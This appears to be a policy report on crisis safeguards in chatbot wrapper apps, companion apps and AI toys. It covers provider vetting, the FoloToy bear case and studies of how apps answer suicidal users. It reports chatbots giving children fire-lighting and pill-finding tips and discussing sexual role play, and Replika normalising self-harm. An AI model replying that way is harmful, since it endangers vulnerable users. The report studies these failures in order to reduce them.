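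A reasonable minimum would be to require any general chat or companion app open to the public to show a local helpline when a user discloses suicidal intent. Anthropic already requires consumer chatbots of every size to disclose that they are AI, so a second rule of this kind would not be a great departure. The burden on developers would be small if the provider supplied the helpline details and the risk score that triggers the message. Human review and alerts to relatives need paid staff, so requiring them of everyone could drive small developers to a provider with looser terms, or to open-weight models that no provider monitors. It would be better to require them only of companion apps above a certain size, or for the provider to sell them as a service.

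A rule requiring a helpline would also be easier to enforce than one requiring "reasonable steps", because an auditor could type a suicidal message into the app and see whether the helpline appeared.

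## How developers are admitted, checked and cut off

OpenAI used to examine apps built on its API before the public could use them. Today a developer can start with little more than an email address and a payment card, and OpenAI relies on monitoring to find developers who break its rules. An app can therefore reach the public without anyone at OpenAI asking how it responds to a user who says she wants to die.

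### How OpenAI reviewed early GPT-3 apps

When OpenAI launched its API in 2020 to sell access to its GPT-3 models, it admitted only customers and uses that it had approved. Each app also had to pass what OpenAI called a "mandatory production review process" before going live. Reviewers asked who would use the app, how risky and open-ended it was, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI considered apps especially prone to misuse if they let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt, a description that fits a general chat app. OpenAI said it would cut off apps that caused emotional or psychological harm or had too few guardrails against misuse by their users.

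Developers applied through OpenAI's Pre-Launch Review Request form, which asked them to describe the app, its customers and its safeguards, such as content filters, monitoring or human review. They also had to film each feature for up to two minutes and include at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a refusal or a request for more information.

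The number of apps was still small. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) counted just over 300 in March 2021, although tens of thousands of developers were already building on the platform. OpenAI then removed the checks in stages:

- On 18 November 2021 it ended the waiting list, so that anyone in a supported country could sign up and experiment. It still reviewed apps before launch, as OpenAI (2021) explained in the announcement.
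- On 25 October 2022, according to the changelog in OpenAI's usage policies, it stopped making developers wait for approval. They could launch as soon as they had submitted OpenAI's App Registration form, provided that they followed the rules and sent OpenAI an identifier for each end user.
- On 9 November 2022, just 15 days later, it dropped registration as well.

The identifiers are a striking detail. OpenAI once made them a condition of launching without approval, but it now only recommends them.

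In a notice quoted in the developer forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, OpenAI argued that monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively while "reducing up-front friction for developers". A spokesperson added, in TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models by default*, that OpenAI had approved the overwhelming majority of apps anyway and that its monitoring had improved significantly over the previous year. TechCrunch also noted that an automated system would save staff time and let OpenAI admit more apps while it was under pressure to make money. TechCrunch reported the change as new in March 2023, though the changelog dates it to the previous autumn.

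The high approval rate is weak evidence that the reviews were unnecessary. Developers who knew they would have to list their safeguards had a reason to build some first, and people with reckless ideas may never have applied. The spokesperson also didn't say how many apps OpenAI had sent back for changes.

Monitoring can work well against spam or harassment because the evidence is in the text that passes through OpenAI's servers. It is much less useful for finding apps that lack a crisis feature. OpenAI can see a suicidal message and the model's reply, but not whether the app showed a helpline beside them, which a reviewer could have checked by watching a two-minute video.

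### Signing up as a toymaker

In March 2026 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, a study of how easily a toymaker can get access to the leading AI companies' models. The group's researchers signed up as developers and recorded what each provider asked them. Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* describes the study in detail, as does NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten version of an NBC News report.

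Landymore reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked PIRG's researchers "no substantive vetting questions". Only Anthropic asked how they intended to use its models and whether the product was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. They also searched online for toys whose sellers claimed to use the companies' models.

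| Provider | Questions about the product at sign-up | PIRG built a simulated bear | Toys on sale that claimed to use its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None of substance | Yes | More than 20 |
| Google | None of substance | Yes | 5 |
| Anthropic | Intended use, and whether it was for minors | Yes | Some; number not reported |
| xAI | None of substance | No | Some; number not reported |
| Meta | None of substance, according to Landymore | No | Not reported |

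*20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, by da Costa, reports that the researchers signed up as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.," an obvious clue that the providers may have missed. The article also makes doubtful claims about radio waves and children's health, so the sign-up name needs better confirmation.

The finding is most awkward for Google, because its terms forbid using the Gemini API in products for children. One question at sign-up could have shown that PIRG's bear was a prohibited use. OpenAI permits such products, so it had no reason to turn PIRG away, but it could have pointed the researchers to its guidance.

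Anthropic also permits products for minors. Neither account includes PIRG's answer to Anthropic's question or explains what Anthropic did with it. More worryingly, NBC's reporters found that Anthropic's extra guidelines on minors never appeared when a developer signed up as an "individual" instead of an "organization". A solo developer building a thin wrapper could easily choose "individual" and never learn that the guidelines exist.

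PIRG's study tested how developers are admitted. It provides little evidence about monitoring, because a few messages between researchers and a toy bear give a provider's classifiers almost nothing to detect. The toy counts are also uncertain because they rely on sellers' claims. Some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both OpenAI's and Google's systems, so fewer than 20 toys may use OpenAI's models. The number could also be higher, since toymakers don't have to advertise their supplier.

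OpenAI responded that its rules apply to every API developer, that it runs classifiers to help prevent harm to minors, and that it acts when it finds violations. These measures apply after admission and don't explain why OpenAI asks developers so little beforehand. R.J. Cross, who led the study, told Landymore that in OpenAI's place she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for children. Such a list would take little effort to keep, and without one a provider can't easily warn these developers about a new risk or select their products for testing.

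### The FoloToy case

PIRG had shown in November 2025 how badly a toy built on a provider's model could behave. It tested four chatbot toys for its annual "Trouble in Toyland" report, including Kumma, a teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The dangers of AI-powered toys* (Stokel-Walker, 2025). OpenAI had released GPT-5 that August, so FoloToy was not following OpenAI's advice to use its newest flagship models for minors.

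Kumma gave PIRG's researchers detailed instructions for lighting a fire, told them where to look for pills, and discussed sexual fetishes at length, including role play between a teacher and a student.

OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, as it confirmed in OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). OPB reported on 20 November that the suspension happened earlier that week, but Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* dates it to the day after PIRG's report, which came out the previous week. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension.

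FoloToy's chief executive told CNN that the company had withdrawn its Kumma bear, according to The Mining Journal's *Advocates warn parents about AI toys* (2025). An email from the U.S. PIRG Education Fund to its supporters said FoloToy had suspended sales of all its AI toys because of the report. The company carried out an internal safety audit. By 12 December, Kumma was back on sale and PIRG had tested it again. A retest is useful to parents, but its results apply only to the bear as it was that day, because FoloToy can change the model or the system prompt without changing the physical toy.

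In March 2026, FoloToy was still claiming to offer GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked. Both statements can't be straightforwardly true unless FoloToy was getting the model some other way. There are several possibilities:

- FoloToy's claim was false or out of date.
- It had opened a new account under another name, which would be easy if OpenAI asked only for an email address and a card.
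- It bought access through another company, such as Microsoft.
- It was using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, as Landymore suggests, in which case the GPT-5.1 label was wrong.

OpenAI has not given enough detail to show whether a suspension keeps a developer from returning. It could at least say whether a suspension covers the company and its owners or only one account, since a developer banned from a single account could easily open another.

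### What the case shows about detection

OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG, an outside group, had bought the company's Kumma toy, talked to it and published the results. If Kumma was using OpenAI's API directly, its conversations were already passing through OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's classifiers may have missed the dangerous replies, or flagged them without anyone acting. There may also have been few dangerous replies until PIRG's researchers began asking about matches and sex. In that case fewer children may have been harmed, but monitoring would still be unable to detect an unsafe toy until someone had an unsafe conversation with it.

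We can't infer from one case how often OpenAI's monitoring fails, because the press reports on developers that outsiders catch. A developer that OpenAI quietly suspended after its own classifiers flagged it would probably never make the news.

Official descriptions of enforcement don't fill this gap. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes automated detection, reports from users and review by staff. OpenAI may warn an account holder, restrict the account or close it, and the account holder can appeal. But OpenAI doesn't say how many developers it has warned or suspended, so it's unclear how unusual FoloToy's case is. Anthropic promises to audit organisations that serve minors "periodically", without saying how often or how it chooses them. If developers who sign up as individuals never see the guidelines, Anthropic may also struggle to identify everyone it should audit.

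Suspension figures would be more useful if they were broken down by type of app and by how the provider discovered the problem. If OpenAI's own monitoring found most of the offending developers, FoloToy would look like an exception. If journalists and consumer groups found most of them, OpenAI's argument for ending pre-launch review would be much weaker.

Reports from users are unlikely to make up for weak monitoring in wrapper apps and toys. A parent who hears a teddy bear say something alarming will probably complain to the shop or the toymaker, and may not know which company supplied the model. Cross argues that the public has an interest in knowing which models they are dealing with. Providers could require every consumer app or toy to name its model supplier and include a link for reporting problems to that supplier. This would cost developers very little and also expose false claims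 about which model a product uses.

FoloToy also lost its access because of what its bear said. OpenAI's rules don't require a crisis feature, so better detection alone would find more toys that talk about matches, but few more apps that leave a distressed user without help.

### Asking developers what they are building

The simplest reform is to make every developer declare what an app does, who it is for and whether minors are likely to use it. The declaration takes a few minutes. The provider could then show each developer the relevant guidance, including those who sign up as individuals, and would know which apps to monitor for signs of distress among users.

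A provider can discourage false answers by comparing the declaration with the system prompt. The prompt for a talking toy will normally tell the model that it is speaking to a young child, so that it doesn't respond as it would to an adult. If an account declares a customer-service tool but sends instructions for a toy bear, the provider should review it. Software could make this comparison while processing a request, without storing the child's words.

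A false declaration would also give the provider a clear reason to close the account, without having to prove that anyone came to harm.

Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a child advocacy group, told NBC News that AI companies should keep their models out of children's products altogether by better scrutinizing the companies that use them. Google already has such a ban, but five toys were still described as using its models, so it is the scrutiny that would make a difference. A complete ban would also exclude tutoring tools used under a school's supervision, which seems hard to justify.

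### Checking identities and approving apps

Identity checks are meant to stop banned developers from returning with a new email address. A provider could require proof of who owns a company before its app goes beyond a small number of users. The check would not make any app safer, since an honest, identified developer can still forget to plan for suicidal users. It would also exclude some hobbyists and people without the right documents, so it makes more sense for companion apps and children's products than for every customer who spends a few dollars on the API.

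Certification would be the strictest option. The provider or an independent laboratory would test consumer apps before launch and approve only those that met a standard. To see how an app treats users in distress, the tester would send it scripted messages and check both the model's reply and anything else shown on the screen.

In a statement published by Fairplay, Cross said that little is known about how companies test AI toys, and that testers could easily have spotted many of the problems PIRG found.

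The cost depends heavily on how many apps the provider reviews and how thoroughly. These figures are only illustrative, and assume that a full-time reviewer works 1,800 hours a year:

| Apps reviewed each year | Time per app | Total hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 companion and children's apps | 10 hours | 50,000 | 28 |
| 100,000 consumer apps of all kinds | 2 hours | 200,000 | 111 |

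A large provider could afford either team, but delay is a more serious problem, as OpenAI's experience with another kind of review shows. OpenAI still reviews software that outside developers want to offer inside ChatGPT, according to its *Plugin guidelines*. Developers must submit connection details and testing instructions, according to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*. A companion app that uses OpenAI's models can therefore launch elsewhere without any review, even though OpenAI reviews small add-ons that appear under OpenAI's name.

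Some developers have found the ChatGPT process slow. One wrote in the forum thread *I submitted an app, how long should the review process take?* that they had applied in December 2025 and been rejected on 2 March 2026. In another thread, *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, a developer complained that they couldn't publish a simple bug fix. These are anecdotes, and developers who got a quick answer had less reason to post. But a three-month wait could ruin a two-person company, while it would barely affect a large competitor. Delaying a bug fix could also make an app less safe if the bug is in its crisis feature.

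Certification also goes out of date. The day after approval, a developer can rewrite the system prompt or replace the model that passed the test with a cheaper one. Certifying every version would be impractical, so a provider would need to repeat some tests without warning.

### Resellers and other ways round the checks

A provider can only vet the customers it knows about. If developers buy access through a reseller, the provider may see only one large account, with many unrelated apps behind it. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required prior approval for any "model-access intermediary", a service that lets third parties use OpenAI's models directly. Using the models to power an app's features does not by itself require approval.

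It is unclear whether this rule covers the thinnest wrappers. Chat & Ask AI, for example, let users choose a model and talk to it with little in between, which is close to direct access. OpenAI probably means the rule for resellers, but applying it to general chat apps too would bring back pre-launch review for many of the apps most like ChatGPT.

Some apps ask users to supply their own API keys. The user is then the provider's customer, so the person who designed the app never has to declare anything to the provider. When OpenAI ended registration in 2022, developers in the forum thread about the change disagreed about whether it allowed this. Strict checks, like strict terms, could also drive some developers elsewhere.

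These loopholes limit what vetting can achieve, but questioning developers is still worthwhile. Many developers of unsafe apps are probably careless rather than devious, and careless developers will usually answer a direct question. FoloToy openly advertised its use of OpenAI's models, and PIRG found more than 20 toys whose makers did the same.

### A review that doesn't hold up launch

Under OpenAI's short-lived system of October 2022, developers had to submit a form and a video, but could then launch immediately. Forum users in *New Open AI App Review Process* called it "a sort of self-assessment". This is a sensible middle course, and providers could bring it back for general chat apps, companion apps and products for children, while exempting programming tools and internal business software.

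Developers would describe on the form how their app responds when a user expresses suicidal intent, and show that response in the video. Those who had never thought about this would have to decide on a response before launch. A dishonest developer could fake the video, but adding a helpline to the real app would often be easier.

The provider could also test the system prompt automatically by running its own model with that prompt and sending it a few dozen scripted messages, some written as if by a user in crisis. This would catch a companion app whose instructions made the model play along with a user's suicidal thoughts. The test would not show whether the app displays a helpline, so the provider would still need the video.

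After launch, the provider's staff could test the products themselves, as PIRG did. PIRG has far less money than OpenAI but has already done much of the work of finding the 20 or so toys that claim to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI could buy these toys, check their makers against its customer list and spend an afternoon talking to each toy. It would quickly learn which claims were false, which developers it had failed to identify, and which toys said nothing useful when a child told them she was unhappy.

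## How third-party apps handle a crisis in tests

Researchers have tested finished chat apps much as PIRG tested toys, by posing as people in trouble and recording the responses. Most of the companion and consumer mental-health apps did badly. But in most of the tests, the researchers didn't identify the model behind each app, so a poor result is weak evidence that ChatGPT's crisis features would have made the app safer.

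### Giving the right emergency number

In 2025 Wojciech Pichowicz, Marek Kotas and Patryk Piotrowski published a test of 29 apps in the journal *Scientific Reports*. All 29 were advertised as mental-health support, according to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*. The researchers sent each app increasingly alarming messages based on the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians use to assess how close someone is to acting on suicidal thoughts. The messages began with the user feeling very depressed and ended with the user about to take a bottle of pills. The researchers checked whether each app responded consistently, gave the correct emergency number, recommended a specialist and made its limits clear.

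No app met the full criteria. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 studies, reports that 51.72% of the apps met a more relaxed standard and 48.28% were inadequate, which works out to 15 and 14 apps.

The most common mistake was giving the wrong emergency number. Most apps gave American numbers when the user hadn't mentioned a location. Pichowicz told Science in Poland that even after the user entered a country, only slightly more than half of the apps gave the correct local number.

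The university's summary does not name the models behind the apps, but this mistake can still be partly explained. If an app's first reply gives a user in Poland an American number, the developer has probably not given the model the user's country, which the app could get from the phone's settings. Better app software would fix this with any model. If the number is still wrong after the user says she is in Poland, the cause could be a model that lacks information about Polish helplines or a fixed message that the developer wrote for all users.

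The standard was also demanding. An app that responded kindly and urged the user to call for help would presumably still have lost marks if it never said it was unsuitable for a crisis. So the finding that no app was adequate doesn't mean all 29 ignored a suicidal user.

### Companion apps and general assistants

In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) used the same scripts to compare 15 companion apps with 10 general assistants. They chose these 25 from the most visited consumer chatbots, leaving out pornographic chatbots and those made specifically for mental health.

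One researcher posed as a teenager and had three conversations with each chatbot, one involving suicidal thoughts, one sexual assault and one substance use, which produced 75 transcripts. Two paediatricians rated the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The first three rows of the table show how often a chatbot got the highest of three possible ratings.

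| Result | Companion apps (45 conversations) | General assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate | 22% | 83% |
| Empathetic | 42% | 93% |
| Understandable | 71% | 97% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed more help | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |

The companion apps even did worse on empathy, although emotional connection is what they sell.

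The researchers treated the 75 conversations as independent in their statistical test, but three conversations with the same chatbot are likely to be similar. At the extreme, if every chatbot behaved identically in all three, the study would have only 25 independent observations, and the referral rates would be roughly 2 out of 15 and 7 out of 10. A difference that large would still arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the finding still holds.

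The cause of the difference is less clear. The article does not name the model behind each app, and some companion apps may not use a provider's model. Missing crisis features are probably not the main explanation, because the researchers analysed their data between March and July 2025, before OpenAI launched most of ChatGPT's crisis features, and the paediatricians rated transcripts rather than everything on the screen. The general assistants did well mainly because of what they wrote. If a companion app uses an equally good model and still writes a worse reply, the most likely cause is the system prompt, perhaps because it tells the model to stay in character.

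Only 7 of the 15 companion apps had written rules on self-harm content, compared with all 10 general assistants. Five of the companion apps and four of the assistants had some form of age check, but the researchers counted asking for a date of birth as a check, and teenagers can enter a false one.

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes 1,674 exchanges between the companion app Replika and simulated users in 25 high-risk scenarios. Replika often mirrored or normalised what these users disclosed, including self-harm, food restriction and violent fantasies, when it should have redirected them. If a user writes that cutting herself brings relief, for example, Replika might reply that it's good to have a way to cope. The test doesn't separate the effects of Replika's model from those of the personality its developer has built around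 it, so it can't show whether a different system prompt would have prevented these replies.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compares companion apps and general-purpose models in identical conversations that follow a user through five stages of risk, with particular attention to the change from suicidal thoughts to planning. This usefully adds to the tests above, because an app that handles vague despair well may not detect when a user starts to make plans.

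### Warning signs that build up

Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* covers five apps, tested between 15 January and 29 April 2026. Anyone could download three of them (Wysa, Earkick and Youper), while the other two (Alongside and Sonar) were supplied through schools. The charity's researchers used test accounts for children aged 8 to 15 and had more than 3,100 exchanges covering 13 conditions, from anxiety to psychosis. They began with everyday problems, such as stress at school, then moved on to serious ones. Psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab reviewed all the transcripts.

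The charity's summary gives ratings and examples rather than failure rates. The charity rated Wysa an "unacceptable" risk. Wysa has more than 6 million users and accepts anyone aged 13 or over. The rating covers only its consumer app, not the separate product for children that the company sells to schools and health services.

The consumer apps most consistently failed to recognise when a series of hints together pointed to an emergency. In one conversation with Wysa, a tester mentioned vomiting to feel better, extreme exercise and red marks on her knuckles, a recognised sign of repeated self-induced vomiting. Wysa asked how she felt about the changes and offered breathing exercises. It started its crisis procedure only after a tester named a laxative. It also congratulated a user on losing weight after the user had shown several signs of an eating disorder.

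An app that judges each message separately will easily make this mistake. Wysa may have a keyword filter, which would explain why the laxative triggered it, but a model that is poor at connecting facts could behave the same way. Common Sense Media does not name the models behind any of the five apps.

Other failures clearly came from the app's own design:

- When a user expressed suicidal intent, Wysa displayed a menu of options that included "You misunderstood". Choosing it ended the crisis procedure, with no further questions.
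- Wysa helped a tester write a safety plan, a list of steps to take when suicidal thoughts return, and later the same day couldn't find it.
- In the consumer apps, a user who had disclosed suicidal thoughts could open a new chat, and the app behaved as if nothing had happened.
- Wysa required no login and never asked for an age, so it had no way to treat a 13-year-old differently from an adult.

A developer could fix the first of these problems by adding a follow-up question, and the second and third by saving a little information between chats. A better model would not fix any of them. Both fixes are ordinary software changes that don't require clinicians on duty, although a clinician should help write the question.

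The consumer apps also responded poorly when they did recognise a crisis. They either ended the conversation or told the user to seek help without giving a specific number. One repeatedly told users to contact a crisis line but never said which one. A developer can add this information with one line of text, so it is discouraging that apps sold for mental health left it out.

Earkick and Youper disappeared from app stores in April 2026, during the testing. Youper disappeared shortly after Common Sense Media sent all five companies its preliminary findings. Neither company publicly explained why, and the timing alone doesn't prove a connection. The two apps had reported more than 3 million users between them, and the charity found that the companies gave these users no warning and no referral to other help. A distressed user of a small app can therefore lose the whole app, including its crisis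 feature, however poor, and any safety plan saved in it.

### Apps that bring in a person

Most of these tests reward an app for giving a hotline number or recommending professional help, but a real case shows that this may achieve little. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided in ChatGPT for months, using a prompt from Reddit that told it to act as a therapist called Harry. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, it advised her to see a professional, make a safety plan and contact 988.

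That reply would have scored well on several of the criteria above. But her parents, her best friend and her human therapist didn't know how serious her condition was. It is unclear whether she ever contacted 988. Her mother believes having the chatbot kept her from confiding in other people, which is plausible but impossible to establish from one case. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained in assessing suicide risk.

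Rottenberg used ChatGPT itself, before OpenAI added most of its crisis features. A therapy app that adds little to the underlying model works in much the same way, with a developer's system prompt in place of the prompt from Reddit.

Alongside and Sonar work quite differently, but both are more protective because they involve people. Common Sense Media rated Alongside low risk and Sonar minimal risk. Both services led to a phone call within 15 minutes, a response that ChatGPT's parental alerts did not match.

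Students using Sonar exchange text messages with human coaches rather than with its AI, which suggests replies, summarises earlier conversations and flags concerns. When testers simulated disordered eating and psychosis, Sonar's staff phoned the emergency contact and told the school while the coach was still chatting with the supposed student. The coach also told the student about the call. If nobody answers the call, Sonar contacts the local authorities.

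Alongside uses a chatbot with prompts written by clinicians. When a conversation becomes risky, the chatbot asks the student a fixed set of questions and alerts the school. It tells the student that the counsellor will see the answers but not the earlier chat, and lets the student add a message. Alongside also disables the chat for anyone who sends more than 60 messages within three hours. This discourages dependence, but a student could reach the limit in the middle of a crisis.

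Alongside's alerts depend on its software rating risk correctly. In at least one test, the software labelled a disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", and a counsellor who relied on that label might never have opened the conversation. Sonar's coaches could also trust the software too much, and a busy coach might begin approving the AI's suggested replies without thinking about them.

The 15-minute calls are encouraging, but they were made in a handful of simulated crises. They also depend on the school having accurate contact details and on someone being at work. Common Sense Media advises parents to ask what happens outside school hours, when a teenager may be most likely to be alone with her phone. A fast response to a crisis also doesn't prove that an app improves mental health in general. In the largest study of Alongside, users' distress had fallen after one month. By the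 third month, the improvement across all students had gone, though students who began with more severe distress still showed one.

Common Sense Media concludes that the school services did better because of design choices, not the underlying models. Its evidence that design matters is good, because no model can phone a parent by itself. However, the charity didn't test different apps on the same model, so it hasn't shown that the models made no difference. Elbarbary and colleagues go further, concluding that clinical design determines whether a chatbot is effective in suicide care, whatever the technology. But the 11 studies in their review measured success in many different ways, and the studies of clinical products didn't use the same test as the studies of commercial apps.

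The review includes one clinical chatbot whose model is known. Cui and colleagues (2025) built a self-help website on OpenAI's GPT-4, with instructions based on an established three-part method for responding to a crisis: assessment, crisis intervention and trauma treatment. The chatbot scored highly on all six of their measures, including emotional support, safety and privacy, and user satisfaction. Elbarbary and colleagues attribute the result largely to carefully structured prompts and say it needed no new clinical training data, which is promising for developers. The result isn't directly comparable with the poor results for the 29 apps, though, because high ratings for support and satisfaction don't show that the chatbot would pass the escalating script used on those apps.

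Another clinical product in the review, Jaspr Health, runs on tablets in hospital emergency departments. In a small randomised trial, patients who used it received more of the recommended suicide-prevention care than other patients and were less agitated. Because they were in a hospital with staff nearby, the trial is good evidence for combining software with clinical care but provides almost no evidence for a stand-alone app.

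### Separating the app from its model

The table shows how much each test can reveal about the cause of a failure.

| Test | Model behind the app | What the researchers assessed |
|---|---|---|
| 29 mental-health apps, described by Wroclaw Medical University | Not named in the university's summary | Replies, including emergency numbers |
| Brewster and colleagues | Not named in the article | Transcripts |
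| Common Sense Media | Not named | Transcripts, crisis menus, alerts and phone calls |
| Cui and colleagues' crisis chatbot, reviewed by Elbarbary and colleagues | GPT-4 | Ratings of support, safety and other qualities |

*Safety of Large Language Models in Addressing Depression*, an older study, tested mental-health chatbots that members of the public had created on a website called FlowGPT. The researchers sent each chatbot the same simulated patient's messages in the same order, regardless of how it replied. Because all the chatbots ran on ChatGPT 3.5, consistent differences between them would have to come from their instructions. The model is now long out of date, but the study's design is worth copying.

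Chat & Ask AI, the large wrapper app whose data leaked, would be a convenient subject for a newer version of the test. Its users can choose between several providers' models, so a tester could change the model while keeping the app the same. The tester could also send the same messages through the API and to the provider's own app, as in the five-condition experiment proposed earlier. This would help separate the effect of the app's system prompt from the effect of missing crisis features.

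*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) begins part of this work by comparing replies obtained through APIs with those from consumer apps. Adding a few wrapper apps to such a comparison would take little extra work, as long as their developers named the exact model they used.

Researchers can also rate an app's features directly, without knowing its model. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* (Knysh and Pohrebniak, 2026) proposes a 65-point score and applies it to six commercial AI products. Its criteria include how easily a user can find help, whether the app lists hotlines and emergency services, and how clear the information is. This measures missing crisis features more directly than rating the chatbot's replies does. One of the two researchers works for Elomia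 Health, an app maker, so someone without a commercial interest should repeat the scoring.

As models improve, wrapper apps that keep up to date will give fewer bad replies, but the remaining failures may be the kind that need software outside the model. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But most leading models were still too willing to help with a task, such as writing a farewell note, when the user's distress should have been obvious.

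### Distressed people do use wrapper apps

The Chat & Ask AI leak is the clearest evidence that people in serious distress use wrapper apps. The exposed messages included requests for suicide notes, which Transluce found most models write too readily.

The examples in 404 Media's report show what users asked, but not how the app replied or how common such requests were. Some may have come from novelists or people testing the chatbot. The database held complete chat histories, so a researcher could in principle have counted the disclosures and rated the replies, but using leaked conversations without the users' consent would be hard to justify. Codeway could do a similar study on its own records, with clinicians and proper privacy controls, and publish only the totals.

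The app handled 300 million messages across 25 million users, an average of 12 each. In the researcher's smaller sample, of a million messages from 60,000 users, the average was about 17. If those totals include the chatbot's replies, the typical user wrote even less. Most people seem to have tried the app only briefly, so session monitoring would have had few messages to analyze in most cases. A helpline message triggered by a single disclosure would have been more useful. However, averages can hide a small group of very heavy users, who may be the most likely to confide in the chatbot.

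Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reported that the leak also exposed data from users of other Codeway apps.

A survey of 1,006 students who used Replika had more hopeful results. The review by Elbarbary and colleagues lists the model behind Replika at the time as OpenAI's GPT-3. Of the students, 90% were lonely, and 43% were severely or very severely lonely. About 30 of them, or 3%, said that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. These are the students' own accounts, and the survey might have missed people who stopped using the app because it had harmed them. Still, if some users do find companion apps helpful in a crisis, removing the apps would also carry a risk.

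Other young people say that chatbots have encouraged them to harm themselves. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% reported this. That is hard to reconcile with tests in which leading models rarely encourage suicide outright. The adolescents may have been using older models or companion apps, or may have counted replies that merely failed to object. The survey covered chatbots in general, so it can't show whether wrapper apps accounted for a disproportionate share of these cases.

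### Estimating how many people are affected

No public figure exists for the number of suicidal people using wrapper apps, but OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, provides a starting point. At the same rate, an app with 200,000 weekly users would have

200,000 × 0.0015 = 300

such users each week. Many would be the same people from one week to the next, so multiplying by 52 would not give a yearly total.

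If the app referred users to a specific resource as often as the general assistants did in Brewster and colleagues' study, about 220 of those 300 would get a referral. At the companion apps' rate, only about 33 would. These estimates assume that real disclosures get the same responses as a researcher's script and that the 2025 rates still apply, though newer models should have improved them.

At the same rate, the developer of even a small app with 1,000 weekly users should expect one or two people to show signs of suicidal intent each week, with a 78% chance of at least one in any given week. The two founders of the "supportive friend" app would probably encounter such a user within days of reaching that size.

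OpenAI says its rate for ChatGPT is an initial analysis that may change materially, because small differences in how it measures rare conversations have a large effect on the result. The rate will also vary with what an app is for, so ChatGPT's may be wrong for other apps. The table therefore includes a lower and a higher assumption.

| Assumed share of weekly users | People showing signs, out of 200,000 |
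|---|---|
| 0.05%, a third of ChatGPT's rate | 100 |
| 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT | 300 |
| 2%, the assumption used earlier for a companion app | 4,000 |

Suicidal intent is only one of the dangers. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At those rates, an app with 200,000 weekly users would have another 140 people in the first group and 300 in the second, although the groups overlap.

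A successful companion app could plausibly have 200,000 users a week. The 15 companion apps that Brewster and colleagues tested had a median of 1.8 million visits a month, or a little over 400,000 a week. If each person visited twice a week, that would be about 200,000 people. But these were among the most visited companion apps, and most others are likely to be much smaller.

The number of apps is even less certain. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a California bill on companion chatbots, calls the number of operators in the state "unknown". It cites one estimate of more than 100 companion apps in active use worldwide, but also mentions "thousands of knockoffs". Neither figure is a count of wrapper apps, and many wrapper apps, such as Chat & Ask AI, aren't companion apps.

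Even for a single well-known app, the available figures differ widely. Codeway claims more than 50 million users for Chat & Ask AI. The leaked database covered more than 25 million, while Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Millions of people's privacy rights reportedly compromised in AI app's data breach* gives more than 10 million downloads from Google's app store. None of these figures measures weekly users. If 1% of the claimed 50 million used the app in a typical week, ChatGPT's rate would imply 750 people showing signs of suicidal intent that week, or 7,500 if 10% did.

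A better estimate would therefore start with weekly users rather than a list of apps, since a few large wrappers may well have more users than thousands of small ones combined. Developers know how many people use their apps each week, and Apple and Google know a good deal about this from their app stores. Model providers know how much text each customer sends. If they also asked developers to declare what they were building, they could at least publish how much of their API traffic came from general chat and companion apps.

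## Whether users move from protected apps to unprotected ones

A safeguard in ChatGPT could do more harm than good if it drove enough distressed users to apps that respond worse. Some users left, or tried to, after OpenAI began routing sensitive conversations to other models and then retired GPT-4o, a popular older model. But nobody has published a measurement of how many chatbot users leave because of a safeguard, where they go, or how they fare there.

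### How users reacted to routing and the loss of GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, thought there might be "a small but determined rush" to third-party chat platforms that used GPT-4o through the API.

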